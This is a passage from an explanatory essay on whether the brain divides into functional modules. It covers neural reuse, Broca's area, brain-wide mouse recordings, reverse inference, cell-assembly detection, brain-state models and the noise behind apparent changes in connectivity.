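The wiring diagram would not have revealed these memberships. The ganglion has many electrical synapses, junctions that let current pass directly between cells, and most of them link neurons of different types. More importantly, the anatomical connections stay the same when a neuron changes circuits. Someone who defines modules as communities could fairly reply that the modulatory input changes the strength of the connections, and therefore the weighted graph. But then a community found in one chemical state need not exist in another.

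The reply also doesn't cover every case. *Multi-Stability and Pattern-Selection in Oscillatory Networks with Fast Inhibition and Electrical Synapses* (Bem, Meyrand and colleagues, 2008) describes networks of rhythmic cells that can settle into several stable patterns with no change in the connections or any other parameter, so one weighted graph is compatible with more than one grouping. The study used models and hybrid networks, so it shows that this can happen but not that it happens in a crab.

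The network a neuron belongs to can also change over an animal's lifetime. Le Feuvre, Fénelon and Meyrand (1999), in *Central inputs mask multiple adult neural networks within a single embryonic network*, report that the same lobster neurons first form a single network with one rhythm, which later splits into the separate adult networks.

### How many jobs does a patch of human cortex have?

Researchers cannot follow identified neurons in a human brain scan, so they have counted how many kinds of task activate each region. Anderson argues in *Neural reuse* (2010) that evolution and development often put existing brain circuits to new uses without removing the old ones. If so, a typical region should be active in many kinds of task.

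He collected 1,469 functional MRI experiments from 11 task domains: carrying out, inhibiting and observing actions, vision, hearing, attention, emotion, language, mathematics, memory and reasoning. Each experiment subtracted activity during a control task, which should mostly have removed the activity due to anything the two tasks shared, such as looking at a screen. He then divided the cortex into regions, once coarsely and once finely, and counted the domains in which each region was active.

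| Division of the cortex | Regions active at least once | Average number of domains | Active in two or more domains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 large regions | 66 | 9.09 | 98.5% |
| 998 small regions | 968 | 4.32 | 91.8% |

These counts can exaggerate how widely a region is used, because a single experiment is enough to add a domain to its total. A region with 90 percent of its activations from language experiments and 1 percent from each of the other ten domains would have the same count, 11, as a region whose activations are spread evenly. For small regions, the counts may be too low. These regions average only about 11 activations each, so some of the drop from nine domains to four may come from having less data.

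Anderson, Kinnison and Pessoa (2013), in *Describing functional diversity of brain regions and brain networks*, replaced the count with a measure of diversity. They gave each region a functional fingerprint, which shows how its activations are divided among the task domains. A common way to reduce shares like these to one number is Shannon entropy:

*H* = −Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

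Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of activations in domain *i*. The region dominated by language has an entropy of 0.56, and the region with evenly spread activations has an entropy of 2.40, the maximum for 11 domains. Most regions had some diversity, but the amount varied. Anderson and colleagues treat a fingerprint as a description of a region's tendencies, not a statement of its function.

Some evidence also comes from interfering with a region. Anderson describes a patient study in which electrically stimulating one site in the left angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, disrupted both calculation and awareness of the fingers. In another study, magnetic pulses over the same area impaired both finger awareness and number comparison in healthy adults. These results are stronger evidence that two tasks share a circuit than overlapping activity on a scan, although stimulation, like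 an injury, can affect two neighbouring circuits at once.

### Neighbours in Broca's area

Neighbouring circuits can also distort the counts. Published activations are usually group averages, and averaging can make two specialised patches that lie side by side look like one region with two functions. Using smaller regions helps only up to a point, because the published coordinates are already blurred.

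Researchers have long associated Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, with speech, but it is also active in tasks involving arithmetic, memory, music and movement. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca’s Area*, examined it in 40 people, analyzing each brain separately.

Fedorenko and colleagues used a localizer that compared reading sentences with reading lists of nonwords, each followed by a memory question. Voxels that responded more to sentences were candidates for language. The nonword task was harder, so voxels that responded more to nonwords were candidates for general mental effort. At least 90 percent of participants had both kinds, with the language patch surrounded by voxels that responded more to nonwords. The researchers then tested each patch on a harder and an easier version of six other tasks,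 with 13 to 16 people per task.

The table gives the results for four of those tasks. Areas 44 and 45 are the two parts of Broca's area in Brodmann's map. Each number is a difference in response, in percent signal change. The first row is the sentence-nonword difference that defined the patch, measured in separate data. The other rows are the response to the harder version of each task minus the response to the easier one.

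| Comparison | Language patch, area 45 | Language patch, area 44 | General patch, area 45 | General patch, area 44 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences and nonwords | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | −0.02 | −0.004 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Remembering locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Remembering digits | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Stroop task | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

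The separation is very clear in area 45, but in area 44 the language patch responded almost as strongly to remembering more digits and to the Stroop task (suppressing an automatic response in favour of the right one) as it did to the difference between conditions used to define it. Both tasks involve verbal material, so these responses could still be language processing, but the patch is plainly less selective than the one in area 45.

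The localizer can also miss voxels that respond to both language and effort. Sentences involve more language and nonwords involve more effort, so such a voxel may respond equally to sentences and nonwords. Neither search would then find it, just as comparing sub-task P with sub-task Q misses unit 2. The experiment is good evidence that specialised patches exist and that averaging can hide them, but it is much weaker evidence that shared patches don't exist. In fact, the general patches are themselves shared among all these tasks.

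Other researchers dispute what the localizer finds. *Language-related domain-specific and domain-general systems in the human brain* argues that even a simple reading task like this one activates general-purpose regions, so the supposedly language-specific system covers a large part of the brain. More recently, Bulut (2023) analyzed many published experiments in *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing* and found separate language-specific and general networks connected with Broca's area, but noted that there was still no consensus on how specific the area is to language.

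### A map of the mouse brain during one task

Recording individual neurons avoids the blurring. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of cooperating laboratories, did this across almost the whole mouse brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 139 mice performing the same task in 12 laboratories. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse received water if it turned the wheel correctly, and heard a burst of noise and had to wait if it made a mistake.

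The main analysis covered 62,857 well-isolated neurons in 201 regions. How widely information spread depended on what it was about:

- **The side of the stimulus.** Only 0.5 percent of neurons distinguished left from right in the first 100 milliseconds, once the analysis held the other task variables constant. Even in the visual cortex the figure was no more than about 10 percent, perhaps because many of those neurons respond to other parts of the screen.
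- **The choice.** In the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, 4 percent of neurons distinguished a left turn from a right one. Many were in the midbrain and hindbrain, in regions with no visual responses.
- **The outcome.** Nearly every region responded differently to reward and error.
- **Movement.** Wheel speed was decodable from 163 of the 201 regions.

Which regions represent the side of the stimulus also depends on when we measure them. The primary visual cortex represented it after about 42 milliseconds, but parts of the midbrain and hindbrain did so only after 100 to 120 milliseconds.

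Meshulam and colleagues' results don't establish that nearly every region has the job of processing reward. Mice lick when they get water, and the study could not separate the effects of reward from those of licking. During reward, brain-wide rhythms of about 10 cycles a second closely followed the licking. The decoding method also doesn't control for correlated variables, so a region may appear to carry information about the stimulus when it carries information about the choice. Decoding can show that information is present in a region, but not whether the rest of the brain uses it.

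Still, the spread of movement signals seems robust. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used a newer probe to decode movement from more than 20 brain regions in mice that had learned sequences of licks.

These recordings rule out group averaging as the whole explanation for regions that serve several sub-tasks. But knowing that a region serves three sub-tasks doesn't tell us how many of them any one neuron serves. Different neurons could each serve only one, though single neurons can also respond to several variables at once, which is called mixed selectivity.

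### What is the function of a shared region?

A region that serves several sub-tasks could have one function, several, or none of its own. This assumes that the sub-tasks really do share the region, and don't just seem to because specialised neighbours have been blurred together or because the region's border moves between tasks.

The neuroscientists Cathy Price and Karl Friston favour assigning such a region a single function, described generally enough to cover every task. Their best-known example is a patch on the underside of the left temporal lobe. Other researchers named it after recognising word forms because it responds more to written words than to checkerboards. But it also responds when people name pictures or read Braille by touch, so Price and Friston suggested calling its function "sensorimotor integration".

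The philosopher Vincent Bergeron distinguishes between a part's working, which is the operation it performs, and its role, which is what that operation contributes to a larger ability. The adder in the *Donkey Kong* processor has the same working in every game but a different role in each.

The argument for a single working is that a region's local circuitry limits what it can compute and stays roughly the same from task to task, so one description of its computation should hold in every task.

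Anderson infers that local circuits have fixed workings and that new functions have to recruit them wherever they are. His evidence is that language tasks activate more widely scattered regions than vision or attention tasks do. Long connections take more material and energy, so if any patch of cortex could take on any operation, functions should stay compact. The evidence is suggestive, but language also needs sight, hearing, memory and movement, which would involve distant regions anyway.

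A region would count against this view if the best model of its responses in one task failed in another and no broader model covered both. The stomatogastric ganglion casts doubt on the second premise, because its modulators can alter the properties of the neurons themselves. The philosopher Colin Klein has pressed a more common objection, that labels like "sensorimotor integration" are too abstract to be interesting. Much of the cortex integrates sensation with movement, and the label doesn't predict which new task will activate this patch. The adder's description, "adds two binary numbers", is both general and exact, but few regions of the human cortex have a description like that.

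The philosopher Daniel Burnston thinks a brain region can have different functions in different contexts, so we should stop looking for one description of its function that holds everywhere. On this view, called contextualism, each attribution of a function is correct within its own context. His main example is MT, a visual area that researchers long treated as a motion detector. Neurons in MT also respond to depth, and the kind of information the area carries varies with the situation. Burnston's argument requires that this variation be real and that a claim can be useful to science even if it doesn't apply in every situation. If someone found a single computation that predicted MT's responses in all these situations, the argument for contextualism about MT would fail.

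Contextualism risks being too easy to defend, because whenever a region does something unexpected, we can say that the context was different. We can avoid this by specifying the contexts before seeing the responses, which is hard for "language tasks" but easy in some experiments on crabs. In *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, the crab's LPG neuron fires only with the pyloric rhythm until the researchers apply a particular neuropeptide, and then it fires with a second rhythm as well. The context is a chemical that they can add to the dish, so the claim about LPG's function is testable. Contextualism would be more convincing for the cortex if its contexts were this definite.

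Klein proposes assigning functions to networks rather than to individual regions. On this view, one region takes part in many functions, and functions differ in which combination of regions works together. Anderson's data fit this well, since different task domains used many of the same regions, but each domain had a distinctive pattern of regions that tended to be active together. Pessoa (2014), in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, likewise argues that networks should replace individual regions as the unit of explanation, though he warns that they are not a panacea.

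But networks might be as versatile as regions. If a single network supports language in one task and arithmetic in another, we have the same problem with networks that we had with regions. Anderson and colleagues found that some networks consist of regions with similar fingerprints, while others are fairly mixed. In a mixed network, we would still want to know what each region adds, and to find out we would again have to look at its workings or contexts. Researchers also have to decide where a network ends, and the methods for finding communities require choices too. The clearest evidence against Klein's proposal would be a region that makes the same contribution whichever regions it works with.

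Different views may be right about different regions. An area with very regular circuitry might have a single working, while another changes with its chemical state. The table of activity fits three descriptions of unit 2. The unit could do one thing for two partners, it could have one function during P and another during Q, or the functions could belong to the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3}. To choose between these descriptions, we would need to know what unit 2 sends to its partners and whether that changes.

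### Reasoning from activity to sub-task

Whichever account is right, activity in a shared region does not by itself show which sub-task is being carried out. In one experiment, people in a scanner punished partners who had cheated them, and a region called the striatum became active. Because the striatum is often active during reward, the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Poldrack calls this kind of reasoning reverse inference in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). It is not logically valid, because something other than reward might activate the striatum, but it can provide some evidence.

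Bayes' rule shows how much. Let *L* mean that a language process is running and *A* that the region is active:

P(*L* | *A*) = P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) / [ P(*A* | *L*) P(*L*) + P(*A* | not *L*) P(not *L*) ]

P(*L*) is the probability, before we look at the scan, that the person is processing language. P(*A* | *L*) is how often the region is active when they are, and P(*A* | not *L*) is how often it is active when they aren't. The ratio of P(*A* | *L*) to P(*A* | not *L*) determines how strongly activity in the region indicates language processing.

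Poldrack estimated them from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, using a cube 20 millimetres wide in Broca's area.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 19.1 percent of language comparisons (166 of 869) and 8.5 percent of others (199 of 2,353). The ratio of these rates is a Bayes factor of 2.3, so finding the region active multiplies the odds that a comparison involves language by 2.3. This raises a starting probability of 50 percent to 69 percent, and one of 20 percent to only 36 percent. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence. Finding the region inactive is even less informative, lowering a starting probability of 50 percent only to 47 percent.

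The Bayes factor depended on the size of the region. It fell to 1.7 with a cube 40 millimetres wide and rose to 4.5 with one 4 millimetres wide, enough to raise a 50 percent probability to 82 percent. We would expect this if large regions contain neighbouring areas with different specialisations, as Fedorenko and colleagues found in Broca's area. But the smallest cube has less than a hundredth of the volume of the 20-millimetre one, so its Bayes factor may depend on a handful of experiments.

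Poldrack cautions that the database labels experiments with broad categories such as "language" or "memory", whereas researchers usually want to infer something more specific, such as whether people are working out the grammar of a sentence. The rates also depend on which experiments people have chosen to run and enter.

Unit 2 is always on during both P and Q, so its Bayes factor between the two is 1. We can infer from its activity that one of them is running, but not which one.

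Poldrack suggests that a set of regions might be more selective than any one of them. Suppose two regions are each active half the time in each of two sub-tasks. In one sub-task, either both are active or neither is, and in the other, exactly one is active. Activity in either region alone has a Bayes factor of 1, but the sub-task can always be identified from the two together.

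## Activity patterns that recur at particular times

If a sub-task can be identified only by which units are active together, we could treat that combination as the module. The module is then defined by an activity pattern and the times when it occurs. One unit can belong to several modules, and a module doesn't need dedicated tissue.

In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that groups of neurons that fire together are the elementary units of information processing in the brain (Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues, *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, 2011). Researchers call these groups cell assemblies. Hebb thought the same group keeps becoming active because neurons that are often active together strengthen the connections between them, so activity in some of them can later set off the rest.

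### A pattern and its moments

We can write the rule as a sum. If *x<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the activity of unit *i* at moment *t*, then

*x<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w<sub>ik</sub>* *h<sub>k</sub>*(*t*)

Here *w<sub>ik</sub>* is how strongly unit *i* takes part in pattern *k*, and *h<sub>k</sub>*(*t*) is how strongly pattern *k* is present at moment *t*. In real recordings the two sides match only approximately, but two patterns reproduce the whole three-unit table exactly. P's pattern is (1, 1, 0), Q's pattern is (0, 1, 1), and they occur at these moments:

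| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P's pattern | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q's pattern | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 takes part only in P's pattern, so its activity is the first row. Unit 3's activity is the second row. Unit 2 takes part in both, so its activity is the sum of the two rows.

Other pairs of patterns also reproduce the table. For example, we could use (1, 0, −1) at P's moments and (0, 1, 1) whenever anything is running. But if we forbid negative numbers, P's and Q's patterns are the only pair that works, apart from changes of scale. This is because any usable pattern has the form (*a*, *a* + *b*, *b*), which is a blend of P's pattern and Q's, and mixing blends can't produce either pure pattern.

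Grouping the units by correlation loses this structure. Unit 2 has the same correlation, 0.45, with each of the others, so a rule that puts each unit in exactly one group has to place unit 2 arbitrarily.

### Detecting cell assemblies

A real recording has many neurons, a lot of noise and no labels for the sub-tasks. A widely used method finds assemblies in six steps:

1. Cut the recording into short bins, often 15 to 25 milliseconds long, and count each neuron's spikes in each bin. Rescale each neuron's counts to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
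2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of neurons and arrange the results in a matrix.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a list of weights, one per neuron, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the neurons' variation follows that list. The eigenvalues average 1.
4. Keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are too large to be due to chance.
5. Use independent component analysis (ICA) to turn these eigenvectors into assemblies.
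6. Calculate how strongly each assembly is active in each bin.

Step 4 is necessary because even unrelated neurons will show some correlation in a finite recording. *Disrupted-in-schizophrenia-1 is required for normal pyramidal cell–interneuron communication and assembly dynamics* explains the usual solution, the Marchenko-Pastur law, which gives the largest eigenvalue to expect from neurons that fire independently. For *n* neurons and *B* bins, the formula in *REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains mediate distinct cortical – hippocampal reactivation patterns compared to NREM sleep* is

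λ<sub>max</sub> = (1 + √(*n*/*B*))²

For 50 neurons recorded for 20 minutes in 20-millisecond bins, the threshold is about 1.06. The number of eigenvalues above it is the number of assemblies.

For the three-unit system, the eigenvalues are 1.6, 1.4 and 0. Because one is zero, two patterns are enough. But with three units and eight moments, the threshold is 2.6, which is above all three eigenvalues, so the method would find no assemblies. If the same eight moments kept repeating, it would find one assembly after 6 rounds and both after 12. A short recording can therefore miss real patterns. This example is only an illustration, because the law behind the threshold is meant for large populations.

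The eigenvectors don't yet match the assemblies, because they must be at right angles to one another and the first must cover as much variation as possible. In the example, the first is (0.71, 0, −0.71), which contrasts unit 1 with unit 3, and the second is (0.38, 0.85, 0.38), which involves all three units. Neither resembles P or Q. ICA keeps the plane that these two define and searches it for axes along which activity is as independent as possible. One standard version gives weights of (0.76, 0.62, −0.21) for one component and the same weights in reverse order for the other. These are recognisable as P and Q, but ICA can't separate the two perfectly, because P and Q are never active at the same time and so are not independent.

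The next step is to decide which neurons belong to each assembly. According to *Emerging many-to-one weighted mapping in hippocampus-amygdala network underlies memory formation*, a typical assembly has a few neurons with high weights and many with weights at or near zero. That study counts a neuron as a member if its weight is more than two standard deviations from the mean. *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* instead uses Otsu's method, which splits the absolute weights into the two groups that differ most. In the three-unit system, the first rule finds no members, because none of three numbers can be more than two standard deviations from their mean. Otsu's method picks units 1 and 2 for one assembly and units 2 and 3 for the other.

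This method also allows a neuron to belong to no assembly. *Neuronal Assemblies Evidence Distributed Interactions within a Tactile Discrimination Task in Rats* uses it for that reason. Most alternatives force every neuron into a group, but many of the recorded cells probably belong to none.

Researchers calculate an assembly's strength in more than one way. *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity* multiplies the neurons' rescaled activities in pairs:

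*S*(*t*) = *z*(*t*)<sup>T</sup> *P* *z*(*t*)

Here *z*(*t*) lists the rescaled activities, and the matrix *P* contains the products of the neurons' weights. Researchers usually set the diagonal of *P* to zero so that a burst from a single neuron doesn't count. The simpler option is to multiply each neuron's activity by its weight and add up the results. The two can disagree about when an assembly is active:

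| Strength of P's assembly | While P runs | While Q runs | While idle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products of pairs | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Weighted sum | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The first formula gives P's assembly a fairly high activity at moment 7, even though every unit is off. This happens because units 1 and 2 are both below their averages then, and the product of two negative numbers is positive. The problem matters less in real recordings, where most neurons are silent in most bins, so silence is close to average.

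Recurring activity patterns show only that some neurons fire together more often than independent neurons would. Two neurons that respond to the same flash of light will fire together even if no path connects them. In Hebb's assemblies, the neurons also activate each other. Better evidence would come from finding "reader" neurons that respond to the group as a whole, or from silencing the group only when its pattern appears.

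### Patterns that unfold in order

The pattern in an assembly is a snapshot. If one neuron regularly fires 100 milliseconds after another, their spikes fall into different bins and the method can miss the connection. *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience* introduced a toolbox called seqNMF for such cases. It replaces each snapshot with something like a short film, in which every neuron has a weight at each of several successive delays:

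*x<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) ≈ Σ<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*ℓ*</sub> *w<sub>ik</sub>*(*ℓ*) *h<sub>k</sub>*(*t* − *ℓ*)

The delay is *ℓ*, and *h<sub>k</sub>* now marks when film *k* starts. None of the numbers can be negative. The algorithm searches for films and starting times that reproduce the recording well, and a penalty favours simpler solutions.

In recordings from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, seqNMF found the same sequences that researchers had worked out by hand from the animal's behaviour. It also found sequences in the brains of young songbirds that had never heard a tutor, using only the neural data. This was a harder test because these birds' songs vary so much that researchers can't line up the neural activity with repeated syllables.

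The algorithm can also return patterns in which all the activity is simultaneous, so *Self-organization of songbird neural sequences during social isolation* uses a "sequenciness" score, which it calculates by shuffling the time bins. The score is 0 if simultaneous activity explains everything that the patterns explain, and 1 if it explains none of it.

Sequences make it harder to decide how many modules there are. In the three-unit system, P stops after moments 2 and 5, and Q starts immediately both times. A single sequence, "P, then Q", starting at moments 2 and 5, covers four of the six active moments. If Q never started without P before it, we might call the sequence one module, but eight moments are too few to tell.

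### Independent in space or in time

Harrison, Woolrich and colleagues (2015) apply the same definition to the whole brain in *Large-scale Probabilistic Functional Modes from resting state fMRI*. Each mode is a map of the brain multiplied by a time course. Many sets of maps and time courses can reproduce the same scan, so every method needs an extra requirement to choose between them.

Researchers who apply ICA to brain scans have often required the maps to be independent in space, so that how strongly a place takes part in one network doesn't help predict how strongly it takes part in another. If two networks each cover 10 percent of the brain, independent maps would overlap in 1 percent of the brain, which is a tenth of each network. If the networks actually share half their regions, the method has to distort at least one of the maps.

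Independence in time requires that knowing whether one network is present doesn't help predict whether another is, but it allows their maps to overlap to any extent. Finding such networks takes many time points, and older scanners were slow. *Temporally-independent functional modes of spontaneous brain activity* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2012) used a faster technique that scanned the whole brain every 0.8 seconds. Five people at rest provided 36 ten-minute recordings, or about 27,000 time points. Smith and colleagues used spatial ICA to reduce the brain to 142 nodes, then applied temporal ICA to the nodes' signals to find the 21 strongest modes.

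Two of these modes overlap heavily with the default-mode network but involve it differently. In one, much of that network is active together with areas that resemble a "semantic network" from an analysis of 120 studies of meaning. In the other, activity falls in much of the default-mode network when it rises in a language network that includes Broca's area, and vice versa. A map with one label per place could assign the areas these modes share to only one of them, just as a grouping of the three units can put unit 2 in only one group.

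The 21 modes were reproducible when Smith and colleagues split the data in half, although the sample was only five people and they chose the number 21 themselves. Temporal independence is also a questionable assumption for sub-tasks that cannot run at the same time. If P and Q were independent, they would run together about one-eighth of the time.

### One state at a time

A hidden Markov model assumes that the brain is in exactly one of a fixed number of states at each moment. Each state has its own typical activity and correlations between areas, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current one. Fitting the model gives estimates of these activity patterns and correlations, the probability of each change, and when each person was in each state.

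The three-unit system has three states by this rule, because everything being off also counts as a state. If P and Q were active at the same time, the model would need a fourth state, whereas the assembly description would include both existing patterns.

In *Brain network dynamics are hierarchically organized in time*, Vidaurre, Smith and Woolrich (2017) fitted a model with 12 states to scans of 820 people at rest, each scanned in four 15-minute sessions of 1,200 time points. The states formed two sets, called metastates, and the brain tended to move between states in one set before crossing to the other. One metastate involved the senses and movement, while the other involved areas for language and other higher functions, along with the default-mode network. People switched between the two metastates about 30 times per session, and the same two sets appeared in all 1,000 random resamplings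 of the participants.

How much time someone spent in each metastate was fairly stable across sessions. Vidaurre and colleagues predicted it for one session from the person's other three, and the predictions correlated with the real values at about 0.74. Identical twins were more alike than other siblings, who were more alike than unrelated people.

So the states seem to capture something about individuals, but it is less clear that they are functional modules, since people at rest have no assigned task to divide into sub-tasks. One metastate is called "cognitive" based on what its regions do in other experiments, which is the kind of reverse inference Poldrack warned about.

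States can also show that an average is misleading. In *Temporal Dynamics and Developmental Maturation of Salience, Default and Central-Executive Network Interactions*, Ryali, Supekar and colleagues (2016) used a similar model to study three networks that look separate when researchers average over a whole scan. In two groups of adults, they found that the networks were separate only some of the time.

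Scans of blood oxygen are too slow to show changes that take a fraction of a second. Magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons, is much faster. *Large-scale cortical functional networks are organized in structured cycles* fits 12-state models to several magnetoencephalography datasets and reports that the states tend to follow one another in cycles.

### Units that change groups

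All of these methods use a fixed set of patterns, each active at some times and not at others. A rival approach describes how a fixed set of units changes groups over time. Researchers cut the recording into windows, draw a graph for each window, and stack the graphs in layers. They then look for communities in the whole stack.

Ordinary Q can't do this, because it handles only one graph. Mucha, Richardson and colleagues (2009) extended it in *Community Structure in Time-Dependent, Multiscale, and Multiplex Networks* by linking each unit to itself in other layers. The first difficulty was what to subtract for chance. A unit's link to itself is there by definition, so the expected and actual numbers of such links are the same and cancel out. Mucha and colleagues got around this by imagining a walker who moves at random along the links, both within layers and between them. Groups in which the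 walker tends to stay are communities. This leads to

*Q* = (1/2*μ*) Σ<sub>*ijsr*</sub> [ (*A<sub>ijs</sub>* − *γ<sub>s</sub>* *k<sub>is</sub>k<sub>js</sub>*/2*m<sub>s</sub>*) δ<sub>*sr*</sub> + δ<sub>*ij*</sub> *C<sub>jsr</sub>* ] δ(*g<sub>is</sub>*, *g<sub>jr</sub>*)

The first part is ordinary Q within each layer *s*. *A<sub>ijs</sub>* is the link between units *i* and *j*, *k<sub>is</sub>* is the total strength of unit *i*'s links, *m<sub>s</sub>* is the total for the layer, and *γ<sub>s</sub>* is a resolution parameter that sets how large communities tend to be. The second part adds to the score when a unit stays in the same community in neighbouring layers. *C<sub>jsr</sub>* equals a constant, ω, if layers *s* and *r* are neighbours in time, and zero otherwise. Each δ is 1 if its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise, so the last one restricts the sum to pairs in the same community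 *g*. Dividing by 2*μ*, the total strength of all links, sets the scale.

When ω is zero, each layer is divided into communities separately, and when ω is large, every unit stays in the same community across all layers. Mucha and colleagues show this with four kinds of tie between 1,640 students, such as sharing a room or being friends on Facebook. Their layers are kinds of tie rather than moments in time, but ω works the same way.

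| ω | Communities | Students in a single community across all four layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,036 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 122 | 14.0% |
| 0.5 | 31 | 39.3% |
| 1 | 16 | 100% |

*Revisiting Resolution and Inter-Layer Coupling Factors in Modularity for Multilayer Networks* (2017) objects that multilayer modularity allows links between any two layers, which makes no sense if the layers are in time order. Mucha and colleagues avoided this in their analysis of US Senate votes by linking only consecutive Congresses, but researchers who do the same still have to choose ω, the strength of those links.

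The new score doesn't help with the three-unit system. Suppose we take one window from P and one from Q, and link units that are on together. For any ω above zero, the best solution is a single community that never changes. Unit 3 has no links while P runs, so including it doesn't lower the score.

We can extend the example by pairing unit 1 permanently with unit 4, and unit 3 with unit 5. With *γ* at 1, if ω is below 0.83, unit 2 belongs with units 1 and 4 during P and with units 3 and 5 during Q. If ω is above 0.83, unit 2 stays in one of the two groups throughout, and it doesn't matter which. So whether unit 2 changes modules depends on the researcher's choice of ω.

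### Flexibility and learning

In *Dynamic reconfiguration of human brain networks during learning* (2010), Danielle Bassett and colleagues used multilayer communities to study people learning a motor skill over several scanning sessions. They defined a region's flexibility as the number of times it changed community divided by the number of times it could have. If we group the three units by hand, unit 2 changes community at three of five opportunities while P or Q is running, so its flexibility is 0.6. Units 1 and 3 never change community, so their flexibility is zero.

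They set ω to 1 and also tried other values. Flexibility in one session, measured from the scans alone, predicted how much people would learn in a later one.

But a successful prediction doesn't show that regions move between communities. Noise in the correlations can also make a region appear to change community, and the amount of noise in a person's data could itself predict learning, for instance if restless people produce noisier data and learn less.

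We can describe the three-unit table either as two fixed patterns taking turns or as unit 2 repeatedly changing groups. The two descriptions would differ if both sub-tasks ran at the same time and units could be more or less active. Under the first, the fixed patterns would add to give (1, 2, 1), and no unit would need to change groups. Under the second, three units that had formed separate groups would now form one, which looks like a reorganisation. An experimenter could record each sub-task alone and then both together, and check whether the activity adds up.

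Correlations between units can change even when the activity patterns are fixed. If pattern P includes units 1 and 2, and pattern Q includes units 2 and 3, then unit 2 correlates with unit 1 while P's strength is varying and with unit 3 while Q's is. Smith and colleagues say that their fixed modes account for some of the apparent changes in network structure that other researchers report. It is not yet known how much of the reported change comes from units that actually switch groups.

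Designers of an artificial network can decide in advance which neurons form a module. Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026), in *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, divide a network of spiking neurons into communities with fixed roles, including one for each action. Activity moves from community to community, and the one it reaches determines the action. A training rule that kept activity inside communities helped the network learn to balance a pole. Neither the patterns nor the memberships need to change, because activity moves between fixed groups of neurons.

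### Is the change real?

Flexible communities and many studies of brain states depend on changes in the correlations between regions during a scan. Researchers usually look for these changes with a sliding window. They calculate the correlation between two regions within a short stretch of the scan, move the window along a little, and repeat.

A correlation from a short window is imprecise. *Normative brain-state trajectories reveal deviation from healthy aging in AD*, for example, uses two-minute windows with 40 time points each. Suppose the true correlation between two regions is 0.3 and never changes. Even if all 40 points were independent, 95 percent of windows would give values between about 0 and 0.56. The range is wider in practice because blood oxygen changes slowly, so neighbouring points are not independent. A graph of these values over time would make the brain appear to keep reorganising.

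Longer windows reduce the noise but blur any real change. *Characterizing Rapid Fluctuations of Resting State Functional Connectivity* describes this trade-off and reports that several validation studies recommend 30 to 60 seconds. Savva, Mitsis and Matsopoulos (2019) point out in *Assessment of dynamic functional connectivity in resting‐state fMRI* that researchers often choose the window length by trial and error. A better safeguard is to create artificial recordings with the same average correlations and smoothness as the real ones but no underlying change in correlation, then test whether correlations fluctuate more in the real recordings.

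Hindriks and colleagues (2016) argued on such grounds that sliding windows can hardly ever detect changing correlations in a single ten-minute scan, though averaging over many scans helps. Laumann and colleagues (2017) attributed most of the apparent change at rest to sampling noise, most of the remainder to head motion, and some to drowsiness. If they are right, one unchanging set of correlations might describe the resting brain well enough. They did not dispute that correlations change when people start a task.

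Vidaurre and colleagues agree that sampling noise is a reasonable concern but say that it applies only to sliding windows. Their model estimates each state from everyone's data at once, about 328,000 time points per state. This makes the description of each state precise, but it doesn't show that the brain switches between states. The model's 12 states can also fit differences between people, or a signal that doesn't follow a bell curve. People changed metastate many times within a session, so differences between people can't fully explain the states.

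Vidaurre and colleagues also checked for head motion and sleep. They left out one state that seemed to reflect movement. Each person's average head motion had a correlation of only 0.05 with the balance between the two metastates. Brief movements could still sometimes trigger a switch, because a session average can hide them.

The sensory and motor metastate became more common as the session went on, as would be expected if people were getting drowsy. But people already spent about 20 seconds in it during the first minute, when they were very unlikely to be asleep. Even after the researchers dropped the shortest visits to a metastate, about half of the rest lasted less than 15 seconds, which they consider too short for sleep. The metastates also did not correlate with a questionnaire on sleep quality, but this is weak evidence because the questionnaire measures how well people usually sleep,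 not whether they dozed in the scanner.

*Functional Connectivity of the Brain Across Rodents and Humans*, a 2022 review, says that questions and controversies remain. Many studies still use sliding windows despite their known problems. *Modelling discrete states and long-term dynamics in functional brain networks* expresses more confidence, because models of blood-oxygen, electrical and magnetic recordings at rest give comparable networks. Head motion and blood flow affect these recordings in different ways, so the agreement is good evidence that the networks are real. But drowsiness changes the brain itself, so it could appear in all three types of recording.

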